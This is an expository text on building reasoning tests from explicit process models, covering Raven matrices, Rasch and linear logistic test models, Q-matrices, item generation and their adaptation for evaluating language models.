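# Building reasoning evaluations from explicit process models

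## What a test built from a process model is

A process model is an explicit account of the steps a person or machine takes to solve a kind of problem. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities with tests, sometimes write such a model first and then build a reasoning test from it. They construct problems that require more or fewer of the model's steps and check whether people fail the problems with more steps more often. If so, this is some evidence that people solve the problems roughly as the model describes.

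The method dates from the early 1970s and is usually used to test people. Researchers now also give reasoning tests to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A score on such a test is the share of problems a model got right, which doesn't show how the model solved them. Test-makers call each problem an item and the person or language model answering it the respondent.

### One item and its steps

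Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, describe a typical item from the Raven Progressive Matrices, a widely used nonverbal intelligence test. The item is a grid of three rows and three columns. Eight cells contain a geometric figure with a line pattern. The ninth, at the bottom right, is empty, and the respondent picks its content from eight options. Three rules govern the grid:

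- Each row has one diamond, one triangle and one square.
- Each row has one dark, one striped and one clear line texture.
- The direction of the lines stays the same along a row and changes from row to row: vertical, then horizontal, then oblique.

A respondent can solve the item by comparing the shapes in the top row, noticing the shape rule and checking it on the second row. The bottom row already has a triangle and a diamond, so the answer must be a square. Comparing textures and directions in the same way shows that its line must be dark and oblique. Only option 5 has all three features. Some wrong options fit only some of the rules, so a respondent who found only the shape rule might choose option 2 or 8, and one who found only the texture rule might choose option 3.

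One step can be changed by letting the direction of the lines vary within each row too, so that every row has one vertical, one horizontal and one oblique set of lines. The grid is the same size and the figures look much the same, but the respondent now has to find and remember a third pattern that changes from cell to cell. In the original version, one glance along the row settled the direction.

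The altered item should be harder, judging by what Carpenter and colleagues found when they gave 34 Raven items to 12 students. Across the 32 items that fitted their classification, the number of rules in an item alone accounted for 57% of the variance in error rates, when they left out rules under which a feature stays constant along the row. Including those constant rules lowered the figure to 45%, which makes sense if a constant rule takes respondents little effort. The sample was small, but on the 27 items from the harder of the test's two sets, the students' error rates correlated at .91 with those of 2,256 British adults.

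### How an ordinary benchmark differs

The makers of ordinary benchmarks often work in the opposite order, collecting the items first and interpreting the score afterwards. The makers of the Raven test partly did the same. John Raven wrote items around six kinds of problem and ranked the kinds by intuition and clinical experience. Later revisers kept and ordered items by their error rates, with no theory of how people solve them, so Carpenter and colleagues had to reconstruct the steps from the finished test. The psychologist Susan Embretson writes in *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence* that writing items in traditional test development is "an art, not a science". Typically, 30 to 50% of new items fail when test-makers try them out, often for unknown reasons.

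Benchmarks for language models have a similar history. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of these, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets. Reusing material affects what a score can mean. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A language model's score on them is therefore a poor guide to how it handles large numbers. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed, and the reviewers counted fairly soft evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better.

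In 55.2% of the benchmarks, the makers defined a space of tasks and deliberately chose at least some items from it. But a task space can be a list of topics or situations. Building a process model is riskier because the author has to commit to which steps each item takes and therefore which items respondents should find harder.

### Difficulty, logits and the Rasch model

Testing that prediction requires a measure of each item's difficulty. An item's error rate depends partly on who took the test. Carpenter's students, for example, made fewer errors than the more mixed British sample. Psychometricians want a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the sample, and the simplest way to get one is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960.

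The Rasch model works with the odds of a correct answer, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The natural logarithm of the odds is the logit. A probability of 50% is a logit of 0, 73% is a logit of 1, and 88% is a logit of 2. Each respondent has one number, an ability, and each item has one number, a difficulty, both on the logit scale. If $P$ is the probability that the respondent answers correctly, then

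$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}$$

An item's difficulty is the ability at which a respondent has an even chance of answering it correctly. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between values are meaningful.

A respondent with ability 1 answering an item with difficulty 0 has a logit of 1. The odds of a correct answer are then about 2.72 to 1, and the probability is 2.72/3.72, or 73%. In a study of matrix items written to a design, Embretson estimated that each further rule raised difficulty by about 0.7. Adding a rule to this item would then lower the logit to 0.3 and the probability to 57%. This is only an illustration, because her statistical model also lets items differ in how sharply they separate strong respondents from weak ones, so the figure does not carry over exactly.

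For a respondent with ability 4, the same extra rule lowers the probability only from 98% to 96%. Similarly, when a strong language model is tested on easy items, the extra step may be just as real, but its effect on the score will be hard to detect without a very large number of items.

The Rasch model also assumes that an item is equally difficult for every respondent. This matters for claims about procedure because two respondents who use different procedures may find different items hard, and then no single difficulty value per item describes them both.

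### Radicals and incidentals

A process model divides an item's features into two groups. Radicals are features that, according to the model, change the item's difficulty, such as the number of rules in a matrix. Incidentals are surface features that should not affect difficulty, such as whether the shapes are diamonds or stars. *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R* (Baghaei and Kubinger, 2015) gives the names of people and objects in a mathematics word problem as an example of incidentals.

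*Towards a theory of algorithm-determined cognitive test construction* (1990) is an early source for the first term. It describes five short tests generated by algorithm, with the radicals varied within tight limits and the features that should not matter varied at random. Four parallel forms of each test were given to young army recruits. The forms were statistically equivalent, as expected if the randomly varied features make no difference.

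But calling a feature incidental is a prediction that can be wrong. In *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025) generated 612 picture-based mathematics items from 48 templates and analysed data from 35,058 pupils in Luxembourg. Difficulty depended mainly on the radicals they had planned. They had expected the everyday settings shown in the pictures to be incidental, but the settings also affected difficulty, more so in the early grades, which they could detect only because they had varied the settings.

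A test detail that is incidental for people may matter for a language model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, point to personality questionnaires on which reversing the order of the questions, a change people barely notice, could substantially alter a language model's answers.

The distinction also shows why generating items by computer is not enough. A program can take one good item and swap its names and numbers a thousand times. Sonnleitner and colleagues call this pragmatic approach "weak theory" and report that test developers have moved towards it because working out the cognitive theory takes a lot of resources. The program produces many items, but its author has predicted only that they are equally hard.

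### Construct representation and nomothetic span

Unlike height, reasoning ability is not directly observable. Psychologists call such a quantity a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of the idea. Embretson objected to the tradition that followed on practical grounds, because the relevant evidence could accumulate only once a test existed and so could not guide someone designing one. In 1983 she divided construct validity into two parts.

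Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that produce the answers, while nomothetic span concerns how test scores relate to other measures. Yang and Embretson's *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* lists several ways to study construct representation, including mathematical models of performance, eye-tracking studies and experiments that manipulate the items. The basic tool for studying nomothetic span is correlation.

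Carpenter and colleagues give an example of the second kind. They taught 45 students a fixed strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs while keeping a long chain of subgoals in mind. In their process model, keeping track of goals is a main source of difficulty on the Raven test, so they had predicted a high correlation between errors on the puzzle and errors on the test. The correlation was .77, which supports the model, but it could also arise if the two tasks shared some other demand.

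Much validity research on language models is about nomothetic span. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says the core of construct validity is that benchmarks for the same capability should correlate with each other, and that the correlations should also distinguish between capabilities. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks in which three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained much of the variation in scores. Such findings help predict how a language model will do on a new benchmark. They do not bear directly on a claim like "this language model solves matrix items by finding the rules one at a time", because two language models could have identical scores on all 27 tasks and reach their answers by different steps. That claim is about what produces the answers, so it needs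 evidence about construct representation.

### Required steps and used steps

The phrase "the steps that solve the item" can mean what the task logically requires, what people do, or what a particular language model does. Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

Strictly, a task requires only the right answer, and a list of steps is one way to reach it. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a row of arrows pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock. The row can be described as three values that each occur once, or as an arrow that turns 120 degrees clockwise at each cell. Where two descriptions were available, the researchers used data about people to choose between them, recording the one that their highest-scoring students mentioned most often.

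Evidence about what people do can also contradict a sensible-looking list. Respondents can solve the first few Raven items by eye, for instance by continuing a line, without working out any rule. Yang and Embretson raise a related worry that a quantitative reasoning test does not measure reasoning in the intended sense if respondents mostly get their answers by using information in the wrong options. The list fits the harder Raven items better. Carpenter's students talked aloud while a camera tracked their eyes. On an item with the same structure as the diamond, triangle and square example, one average student looked back and forth between neighbouring cells and named the shapes, then the shadings, then the directions, typically with several seconds between rules.

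None of this is evidence about a language model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) states that "changing the respondent changes what the score could mean". If a step count predicts errors in thousands of people, a reasonable first hypothesis is that it also predicts a language model's errors, but the evaluator still has to test that. A result for one language model also doesn't automatically hold for another.

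A language model may answer directly, so that everything between question and answer happens in its internal computation, or it may first write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that the rest of its output can build on. The same language model might use different steps in the two cases, so an evaluator has to specify which case a process model covers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that traces are "generated text, not direct readouts of internal mechanisms" and advises researchers to treat them as provisional clues, even though a trace can read much like the student talking aloud.

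### Where the method comes from

In 1972 the psychologist Hartmann Scheiblechner published an early study in this line, in German, on how people learn and solve complex reasoning problems. A year later Gerhard Fischer gave the approach its standard statistical form, the linear logistic test model (LLTM), a Rasch model in which each item's difficulty is a weighted sum of the difficulties of its steps. Fischer wanted to break school subjects into small units that learners could master one by one. His example, as Baghaei and Kubinger recount it, was a calculus test with 29 items and eight operations, such as the product rule and the differentiation of a sine. Six of the eight operations contributed significantly to difficulty, and item difficulties calculated from the operations correlated at .87 with those from the ordinary Rasch model. Fischer had estimated the operations' difficulties from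 answers to the same 29 items, so the correlation somewhat overstates the theory's accuracy. From 1983 Embretson, who also published as Susan Whitely, shifted the approach from analysing tests to designing them.

When the method is applied to language models, a good correlation between predicted and observed difficulty does not establish which procedure a language model uses. Suppose a language model fails more often as the number of rules in a matrix goes up, as the process model predicts. It may be finding rules one at a time and losing track of them. But Raven items with more rules also tend to have more figures in each cell, and a language model that never looks for rules could fail because of the extra figures. These are rival procedures, meaning that each can produce correct answers to the same task. The question is whether an evaluator can design items that distinguish rival procedures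 well enough to support a claim about what a language model does internally, and where the inference from difficulty to procedure fails.

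## Writing down the solution steps and generating items from them

Embretson calls the full procedure a cognitive design system. The test-maker drafts a process model, looks for independent evidence that respondents work that way, and rates items on the features that make each step harder. The test-maker then writes blueprints for new items, uses a program to fill them in, and tries the items out on real respondents. Matrix completion, the kind of item in the Raven test, is one of the most thoroughly worked cases.

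### Drafting the process model

A process model taken from the experimental literature, the obvious place to start, may lack steps that test items require. Embretson notes that laboratory tasks are often quite easy and require the respondent only to verify a given answer, whereas test items are harder and have several options.

Carpenter and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the Raven items themselves. They sorted the patterns in the grids into five kinds of rule. The error rates below come from the 12 students whose eye movements they tracked, so they are rough.

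| Rule | What happens along a row | Students' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | A feature keeps the same value | Almost no effect (30% with such a rule, 28% on similar items without) |
| Progression | A size, position or number changes by steps, such as one, two, three black squares | 6% on items with one such rule |
| Distribution of three | Three values, such as diamond, triangle and square, each occur once | 29% on items with one such rule |
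| Addition or subtraction | The third cell combines the first two, or takes one away from the other | 17% on items with one such rule |
| Distribution of two | Two cells contain a figure that the third lacks | 56% on items with three or four such rules |

In the process model, the respondent encodes the first two cells of the top row, decides which figures correspond, and compares them. The respondent then does the same with the third cell and looks for a rule in the pattern of similarities and differences. If some variation is still unexplained, the respondent goes over the row again to find another rule. The respondent then checks the rules on the second row, applies them to the third, as in the diamond, triangle and square example, and looks for the result among the options.

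Each extra rule requires another pass and adds a result to remember during the next one. Carpenter and colleagues call this burden goal management. Some rules also require more abstraction. With a distribution of two, for example, the respondent has to accept that a figure in one cell corresponds to nothing in another.

Working out which figures correspond to each other can be difficult in itself. In one item with rectangles, dark curves and straight lines, the respondent can find the rules only by grouping the figures by whether they are horizontal or vertical. The natural guess, that each kind of figure follows its own rule, does not work. In 74% of errors on items with such ambiguous or misleading cues, the students' comments showed that they had grouped the figures wrongly or found no grouping.

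### Evidence other than error rates

An error rate that rises with the number of rules fits this account, but also many others. To check that their steps were enough to solve the items, Carpenter and colleagues wrote them as two computer programs. FAIRAVEN, meant to resemble a median student, solved 23 of the 34 items, the same as the students' median score. BETTERAVEN solved 32. It can also handle figures with no counterpart, works on one rule at a time, and backtracks when a guess about correspondences fails.

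The researchers then impaired BETTERAVEN by limiting how many rules it could hold before losing track of its goals. It solved 4 fewer items with a limit of five rules, 8 fewer with four, and 11 fewer with three. The failures were mostly on items with many rules, as the goal-management idea predicts.

These results are weaker evidence about whether people take the same steps. The researchers wrote the programs after seeing how the students behaved, and they supplied the list of possible rules in advance. FAIRAVEN's errors were also more concentrated on the harder items than those of students near the median. It missed none of the easier items and 90% of the harder ones, while the students missed 17% and 70%.

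The eye-tracking data are more direct evidence of what people do. On items whose only varying features followed distribution-of-three rules, students scanned a complete line of cells an average of 7.2 times with one rule, 11 times with two and 25 times with three. With more rules, they also looked back and forth between pairs of cells more often, but the number of glances per comparison stayed about the same. We would expect this pattern if harder items require more repetitions of the same small step. However, the analysis included only a handful of items, and only two of them had three rules.

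The recordings also provide evidence against one part of BETTERAVEN. Students typically stated successive rules about 10 seconds apart on two-rule items and about 24 seconds apart on three-rule items. BETTERAVEN took about 23 processing cycles between rules in both cases, which suggested to Carpenter and colleagues that its goal management was too efficient. Comparing only how many items the students and BETTERAVEN solved would not have revealed this difference.

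### Turning the steps into a Q-matrix

A Q-matrix is a table with a row for each item and a column for each step, showing how often each item needs each step. In practice, the columns are often item features that stand in for steps, because mental steps aren't visible in the item. For instance, the number of rules stands in for goal management.

Embretson found a gap in the process model at this stage. FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN worked from hand-written descriptions of each cell, so nothing in the account covered seeing the figures. Carpenter and colleagues had argued that this did not matter for explaining differences between students, who had no trouble making out squares and lines. But a step on which people hardly differ can still make some items harder than others. Embretson therefore added three perceptual features: overlay, where figures lie on top of each other; fusion, where they merge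 into one outline; and distortion, where a figure's shape is deformed. Three of her scored items look like this:

| Item | Rules | Abstract correspondence | Overlay | Fusion | Distortion | Predicted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The predictions use weights that Embretson later estimated from answers to 90 generated items. Every item's predicted difficulty starts at −2.142, each rule adds 0.715, and an abstract correspondence adds 0.784. Item B's predicted difficulty is therefore −2.142 + 4 × 0.715, or about 0.7. Overlay has no weight in her difficulty equation.

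She tried two versions of the process model on the original Raven items. One used the number and abstractness of the rules. The other replaced both with a single memory-load score, on the theory that people try simpler kinds of rule first and have to remember which ones failed. The score adds up the levels of an item's rules, so a more advanced rule raises it even when the number of rules stays the same. With the perceptual features included, the two versions predicted difficulty about equally well (.79 and .81, where 1 is perfect). The rule features mattered most in both versions.

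We can't tell from a near-tie like this which version describes people better. The memory-load version also requires an order in which people try the rules, and the evidence for any particular order is patchy. In a follow-up study in Carpenter's laboratory, people found a progression before a distribution of two in 83% of 86 cases. But BETTERAVEN tries a distribution of three before addition or subtraction, and the students made fewer errors on the addition and subtraction items.

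### Crossing the features

Existing tests are poor material for estimating such weights because their features tend to occur together. In matrix tests, for instance, how the figures are displayed is correlated with the number of rules. Embretson's remedy is to cross the features, which means generating items for every combination of their values. Here is a small design with invented difficulties:

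| | Figures side by side | Figures overlaid |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Four rules | 0.7 | 0.9 |

If an existing test contains only the top-left and bottom-right kinds, the gap of 1.6 between them could come from the two extra rules, the overlay, or both. A test-maker who has all four kinds can compare items down a column to find that two more rules add 1.4, and along a row to find that overlay adds 0.2.

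The crossed design also reveals interactions. If the overlaid four-rule items had come out at 1.8, overlay would add far more difficulty when there is a lot to keep track of, and adding separate weights would give wrong predictions. Some combinations take ingenuity to build. For example, an overlay needs at least two figures, so a one-rule item can include an overlay only if it has a second figure that never changes.

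Embretson and K. A. Diehl ran a larger study of this kind. They started with eight item structures, each of which fixed an item's rules but not its figures. They crossed these with four display types and the presence or absence of fusion, which gave 64 items. The perceptual features affected difficulty and response time, but much less than the rules did.

The earlier set of 90 items shows why it was worth crossing the perceptual features with the structures. In that set, fusion and distortion had negative weights (−0.748 and −0.373), so items with merged or deformed figures came out easier, even though Embretson had added these features to make items harder. She had not varied the perceptual features systematically within structures, so their weights may have reflected other differences between the structures.

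### Generating the items and trying them out

For her first bank of generated items, Embretson wrote 30 structures and produced five items from each, 150 in all. Items from the same structure had the same rules and display type but different figures. She also matched, as far as possible, how their wrong options related to the right one. Otherwise, some items could have been easier because their wrong options were easy to rule out. She put the right answer in a random position.

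Generating items also makes the Q-matrix more reliable. Embretson at first needed raters to score the features of each matrix problem, but a program that builds an item from a structure already has those scores.

A tryout can then check the radicals by comparing items with different structures, and the incidentals by comparing items with the same structure. In Embretson's tryout, the features predicted difficulty nearly as well as they had for the Raven items. They also predicted response times.

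Her later analysis of the 90 items, three from each structure, gave the process model less support. She used an index on which a statistical model that describes every item separately scores 1. A model given only the structure each item came from reached .94, so swapping the figures made little difference. One given only the scored features reached about .74, so the structures evidently differed in ways that the list of features did not capture.

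Once the weights are known, a test-maker can predict the difficulty of a new item before anyone has answered it. Scores based on predicted difficulties are a little less precise, but Embretson reports that adding a few items makes up for this. The main drawback is the initial work, since each new type of item needs several studies of its own.

### A number-series generator

Matrices are awkward to put into text, but number series are text already. Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, proposed five mental operations for solving them, which they call cognitive operators:

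- **Succession:** seeing that each number follows from the one before it, as in 1, 2, 3, 4.
- **Parallel series:** separating two interleaved series, as in 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 6.
- **Clusters:** seeing that numbers belong in groups, as in 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2.
- **Fixed change:** finding a change that stays the same, as in 2, 4, 6, 8.
- **Evolving change:** finding a change that itself changes, as in 1, 2, 4, 7, 11.

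They combined the operators into 13 templates and wrote a program that generates any number of series from each. Two templates were too easy for adults, so they tested the other 11 with five items each. 570 people recruited online took one of two overlapping forms. Part of the Q-matrix is below, with the missing numbers in brackets. The last row gives the linear logistic test model's estimate of how much each operator added to difficulty.

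| Series | Succession | Parallel | Clusters | Fixed change | Evolving change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 4 8 16 (32) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 7 4 14 8 28 16 (56) (32) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 4 7 11 16 (22) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 3 8 10 207 (209) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Added difficulty* | −0.35 | 1.53 | 2.13 | 2.65 | 3.76 |

After dropping six items whose difficulty differed between groups of respondents, Loe and colleagues found that the five operators accounted for 69% of the variance in difficulty. As with Fischer's calculus test, the weights were estimated from the same items, so the figure is somewhat inflated. Scores on the two forms correlated at .60 and .66 with a short general test of cognitive ability, or .79 and .84 after correction for the tests' unreliability. The number series seem to measure much of what other reasoning tests measure.

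The spread within templates is more troubling. For series like the second one in the table, the predicted difficulty was −0.59. Four of the five items had difficulties between −0.91 and −0.19, close to the prediction, but the fifth item's was 3.80. Loe and colleagues think this is probably because the fifth item's two interleaved series had different multipliers, 2 and 3, while the other four items doubled both series. The choice of arithmetic was an incidental in the generator, but in this template it apparently affected difficulty more than any of the five operators did.

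Their Q-matrix also has gaps. The tested items covered eight of the 32 possible combinations of the five operators, and every tested item with clusters also needed a fixed change. Ten of the eleven templates needed either a fixed or an evolving change, never both. The eleventh needed neither and produced series like 1 10 2 20 3 30. The researchers kept three of its items. Without them, they could have estimated how much harder an evolving change is than a fixed one, but not how much difficulty either adds by itself.

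Loe and colleagues suggest that the average participant may have used these operators. Their data fit this suggestion, but an older four-part account of number series gave difficulty estimates that correlated at .98 with those from the new account. Although the new account fitted the answers significantly better, it is hard to tell the two apart by difficulty alone when their predictions are so similar.

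Generators also exist for verbal logic. *Validity and Reliability of Automatically Generated Propositional Reasoning Items* describes one that uses inference rules to produce 15 families of items. Samples of people took the test in English, Chinese and German, and their scores correlated highly with the same general test.

### Cloning a good item

Most generated items come from the less demanding "weak theory" approach. In *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, Gierl and Lai (2013) start from a "parent" item that has already worked and mark the parts that a program can replace. In their example, a surgical licensing question about a hernia, the program varies details such as the patient's age, sex, pain and test results, within limits that keep the case medically coherent. Test-makers choose the replaceable parts through "experience, practice, and intuition". Some call items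 that resemble their parent too closely "clones" or "Franken-items".

Generating items is attractive because it costs less than writing them by hand. Gierl and Lai cite estimates that a 40-item adaptive test given twice a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 items, at $1,500 to $2,500 for each handwritten item. Cloning can also produce items that behave alike, as intended. Embretson describes a study of quantitative items for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, in which clones of the same parent had very similar difficulties and response times. Ability estimates from the clones agreed with people's official GRE scores about as well as two official GRE scores agree with each other.

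Embretson, and Loe and colleagues, instead generate items from a process model, an approach called strong-theory generation. Sonnleitner and colleagues point out that basing a template on a cognitive theory can add evidence of validity and let test-makers predict an item's properties without expensive field trials. The two approaches also differ in what test-makers learn when a prediction fails. If a clone turns out harder than its parent, they learn that some replaced detail mattered. A three-rule matrix that turns out no harder than a two-rule one is evidence against a specific claim about how people solve matrices. Only the second kind of failure is much use for testing a claim about procedure, although clones are still a good way to test whether incidental details affect difficulty.

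### Adapting the items for language models

A language model may have seen a published item and its answer during training. Generating new items with different incidentals reduces this risk, because each new item has the same structure but a different answer. It also helps detect memorisation, since a respondent that had memorised the originals should do worse on the new versions. A model could still have practised the item type, because the generator that Loe and colleagues built is public and anyone could train a language model on thousands of its series.

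Perceptual features such as overlay and fusion don't apply to a matrix written out as text, and a text version skips the visual encoding, as the hand-written descriptions did for FAIRAVEN. If a language model receives the matrix as an image, the evaluator can't assume that the model makes out the figures as easily as college students do.

In text items, the evaluator needs to watch length and tokenization, the splitting of text into the chunks that a language model processes. An item with more rules usually takes more words to describe, so length increases with rule count unless the evaluator prevents it, for example by describing every figure by the same four properties, say size, shading, shape and tilt. In a two-rule item, two of these properties vary and two stay fixed throughout the grid. In a four-rule item, all four vary, and the description is just as long. The fixed properties are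 roughly equivalent to the constant rules, which the students hardly noticed, but the evaluator has to check in the tryout whether a language model ignores them too.

The size of the numbers in a number series needs the same care. Loe and colleagues recommend avoiding series like 3489, 3491, 3493 because they may intimidate people. A language model may struggle with the same series for a different reason, if its tokenizer splits each number into several pieces. The evaluator can keep numbers within a range that tokenizes uniformly, or use each operator with numbers of different sizes and measure the effect of size.

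Automatic answer checking is easier, because the program that generated an item already has the answer, but several details can go wrong:

- An item may have two defensible answers. A series that stops at 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number doubles and with 7 if the increments grow by one. The generator should search for other rules that fit and discard the item if they lead to a different answer.
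- The checker's leniency can change the steps an item requires. If it accepts 1 9/12 as well as 1 3/4, a fraction problem no longer requires simplification, and the Q-matrix should not include that step.
- Some outputs contain no readable answer. Treating them as missing can make long items look easier than they are, if those are the items on which a language model tends to run out of room.

### Q-matrices from reasoning traces

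Drawing up a Q-matrix by hand is slow and partly subjective, so researchers have begun to use language models to help. In *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026) had four language models solve fraction subtractions step by step and label each step with one of four skills: subtracting fractions, simplifying, separating whole numbers, and borrowing. An item's row in the Q-matrix then lists every skill that appeared as a label. For 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, a typical trace borrows to get 3 16/12 − 2 7/12, separates and subtracts to get 1 9/12, and simplifies to 1 3/4, so the item needs all four skills.

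The method worked well on items designed to need known skills. On ten variations of that problem, three of the four language models labelled all four skills every time. The fourth, GPT-4o mini, did so on eight items, although it answered only five correctly. The language models also mostly left out skills an item did not need, so they were not just applying every label they had.

The results were weaker on 11 established test items with an expert Q-matrix. Zhang and colleagues repeated each condition 100 times and used the majority value for each entry. On average, the Q-matrices built from traces matched the experts' on 80.9% of entries, compared with 87.7% when the language models were asked to fill in the whole Q-matrix directly, without reasoning. The trace method was also less stable, with 41% of entries changing at least once across repeated runs, compared with 25% for the direct method.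 Three of the four language models answered at least 98% of the items correctly and their Q-matrices still varied, so wrong answers don't explain the instability.

With the direct method, a language model might be reproducing the published expert Q-matrix from memory, so Zhang and colleagues re-ran the method on items with the same structure but new numbers. Agreement largely persisted, although they could not rule out recall for Claude Haiku 4.5 at low temperatures, where output is least random.

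When the researchers read the traces, they found that many of the disagreements were about labelling. Sometimes a language model performed an operation within a step it had labelled as something else. In other cases the experts had coded the *type* of problem, while the trace reflected the particular numbers. For example, the experts' convention counts 4 4/12 − 2 as needing fraction subtraction, although there is no second fraction to subtract. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the researchers removed the labelling rules for Claude Haiku 4.5, most of the affected entries flipped. Requiring the answer as a mixed number produced extra labels without changing accuracy.

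The expert Q-matrix may also contain errors. Two statistical checks against the answers of 536 people flagged three of its entries as possibly unnecessary, and the language models often omitted two of those three. One Q-matrix derived from traces fitted the answers as well as the experts' matrix did, although the two differed on 18% of entries.

Evaluators can therefore reasonably use traces to draft a Q-matrix and find entries worth debating, but traces are much weaker evidence of the procedure a language model uses. The prompt supplies the list of skills, so any step missing from it can only appear under "other". The Q-matrix also omits the order of the steps. GPT-4o mini consistently tried to subtract first and borrowed only after getting a negative number, while the other three language models borrowed first, but both methods usually produced the same row in the Q-matrix. Evaluators who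 use traces should collect them over many runs, report the exact prompt, and settle the Q-matrix before looking at which items the language model gets wrong, because a Q-matrix revised to fit those errors no longer predicts them.

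## Estimating the difficulty of each step with the linear logistic test model

With a settled Q-matrix and a set of answers, a test-maker can estimate how much difficulty each step adds. The usual tool is the linear logistic test model (LLTM), which produced the operator difficulties for the number series above.

### The formula

The LLTM keeps the Rasch rule that the logit of a correct answer is ability minus difficulty, and adds an equation for the difficulty of item $i$:

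$$\text{difficulty}_i = c + \sum_j q_{ij}\,\eta_j$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is the Q-matrix entry for item $i$ and step $j$. The weight $\eta_j$ is the difficulty that each use of step $j$ adds, and $c$ is a constant.

Suppose the constant for a set of matrix items is −1, each rule adds 0.8 and an overlay adds 0.5. An item with one rule and no overlay then has a difficulty of −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. An item with three rules and an overlay has a difficulty of −1 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.9. A respondent with ability 1 has a logit of 1.2 on the easier item and −0.9 on the harder one, which give probabilities of a correct answer of 0.77 and 0.29.

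The Rasch model estimates a separate difficulty for every item, while the LLTM describes any number of these items with two weights and a constant. To do so, it makes the strong assumptions that two items with the same row in the Q-matrix are equally hard and that a fourth rule adds exactly as much difficulty as a second. Other models relax these assumptions, for instance by multiplying the steps' success probabilities or letting groups of respondents use different strategies.

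### Estimating the weights

The standard estimation method, conditional maximum likelihood, doesn't require the test-maker to know anyone's ability in advance. Take a respondent who got exactly one of the two items above right. The odds that it was the easier one are $e^{2.1}$, or about 8 to 1, whatever the respondent's ability, because ability raises the logit of both items equally and cancels out. In general, if the Rasch model holds, a respondent's total score contains all the information about ability that the answers provide. The method therefore takes each total as given and finds the weights that make the observed patterns of right and wrong answers most probable. Fischer, in *The Linear Logistic Test Model*, treats both estimation and testing this way. The method needs no assumption about how ability is distributed among respondents, as De Boeck (2008) points out in *Random Item IRT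 Models*.

The linear logistic test model estimates step difficulty from differences between items, so it cannot estimate the difficulty of a step that every item needs equally often. Respondents who get every item right, or every item wrong, also contribute nothing to the estimates, because only one pattern of answers gives that total. This is a much bigger problem with strong language models, which may get every item right, than in a school exam, where it hardly matters.

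The cancelling works only if the Rasch model holds, so test-makers check that first. They commonly split the respondents into high and low scorers, estimate the item difficulties in each group, and test whether the two sets agree. If the sets disagree, there is no single set of difficulties for the steps to explain. Baghaei and Kubinger ran this check on a 12-item English reading test taken by 1,550 applicants to PhD programmes at Tehran University. The two groups' difficulties did not differ significantly (p = .32), so they went on to the LLTM.

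When the check fails, some psychometricians suggest deleting the people and items that don't fit, since these may reflect alternative solution strategies. This is reasonable for someone who wants a clean test, but it removes the answers of most interest to an evaluator who wants to know which procedure respondents use.

### Comparing the steps with freely estimated difficulties

The test-maker then compares the LLTM with the Rasch model, which gives each item whatever difficulty fits best. The Rasch model always fits at least as well because it has more parameters to adjust. The test-maker uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the improvement in fit is larger than the extra parameters would produce by chance.

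For the reading test, Baghaei and Kubinger drew up a Q-matrix with four cognitive operations. Three of the 12 items had identical rows, so the LLTM had to give them the same difficulty. Twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of the Rasch model and the LLTM was 1,108, well above the significance threshold of 14, so the four operations did not account for all the differences in difficulty.

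A test-maker can also correlate the difficulties predicted from the steps with those from the Rasch model. In the reading test the correlation was .58, so the operations explained about 34% of the variance. The two checks can easily disagree, because a statistical test on a large enough sample will reject even a useful process model that explains 90% of the variance.

### The record with human respondents

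Several tests did much better than this one, according to the applications that Baghaei and Kubinger review:

| Test | Steps | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer's calculus test, 29 items | Eight operations, such as the product rule | .87 |
| Latin Square Task | How many rows and columns the respondent must consider at once, and the number of processing steps | .85 |
| Fraction items, 2,612 Taiwanese students | Six operations, such as computing and applying judgement | .95 |

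In the Latin Square Task, respondents work out which symbol belongs in a marked cell of a grid when each symbol may occur only once per row and column. The researchers predicted that the most complex kind of relation would add most to difficulty, followed by the middle kind, the simplest kind and the number of processing steps. The estimates followed this order, except that the number of steps ranked above the simplest kind of relation. A predicted ordering is better evidence than a correlation alone because each part of it could prove wrong.

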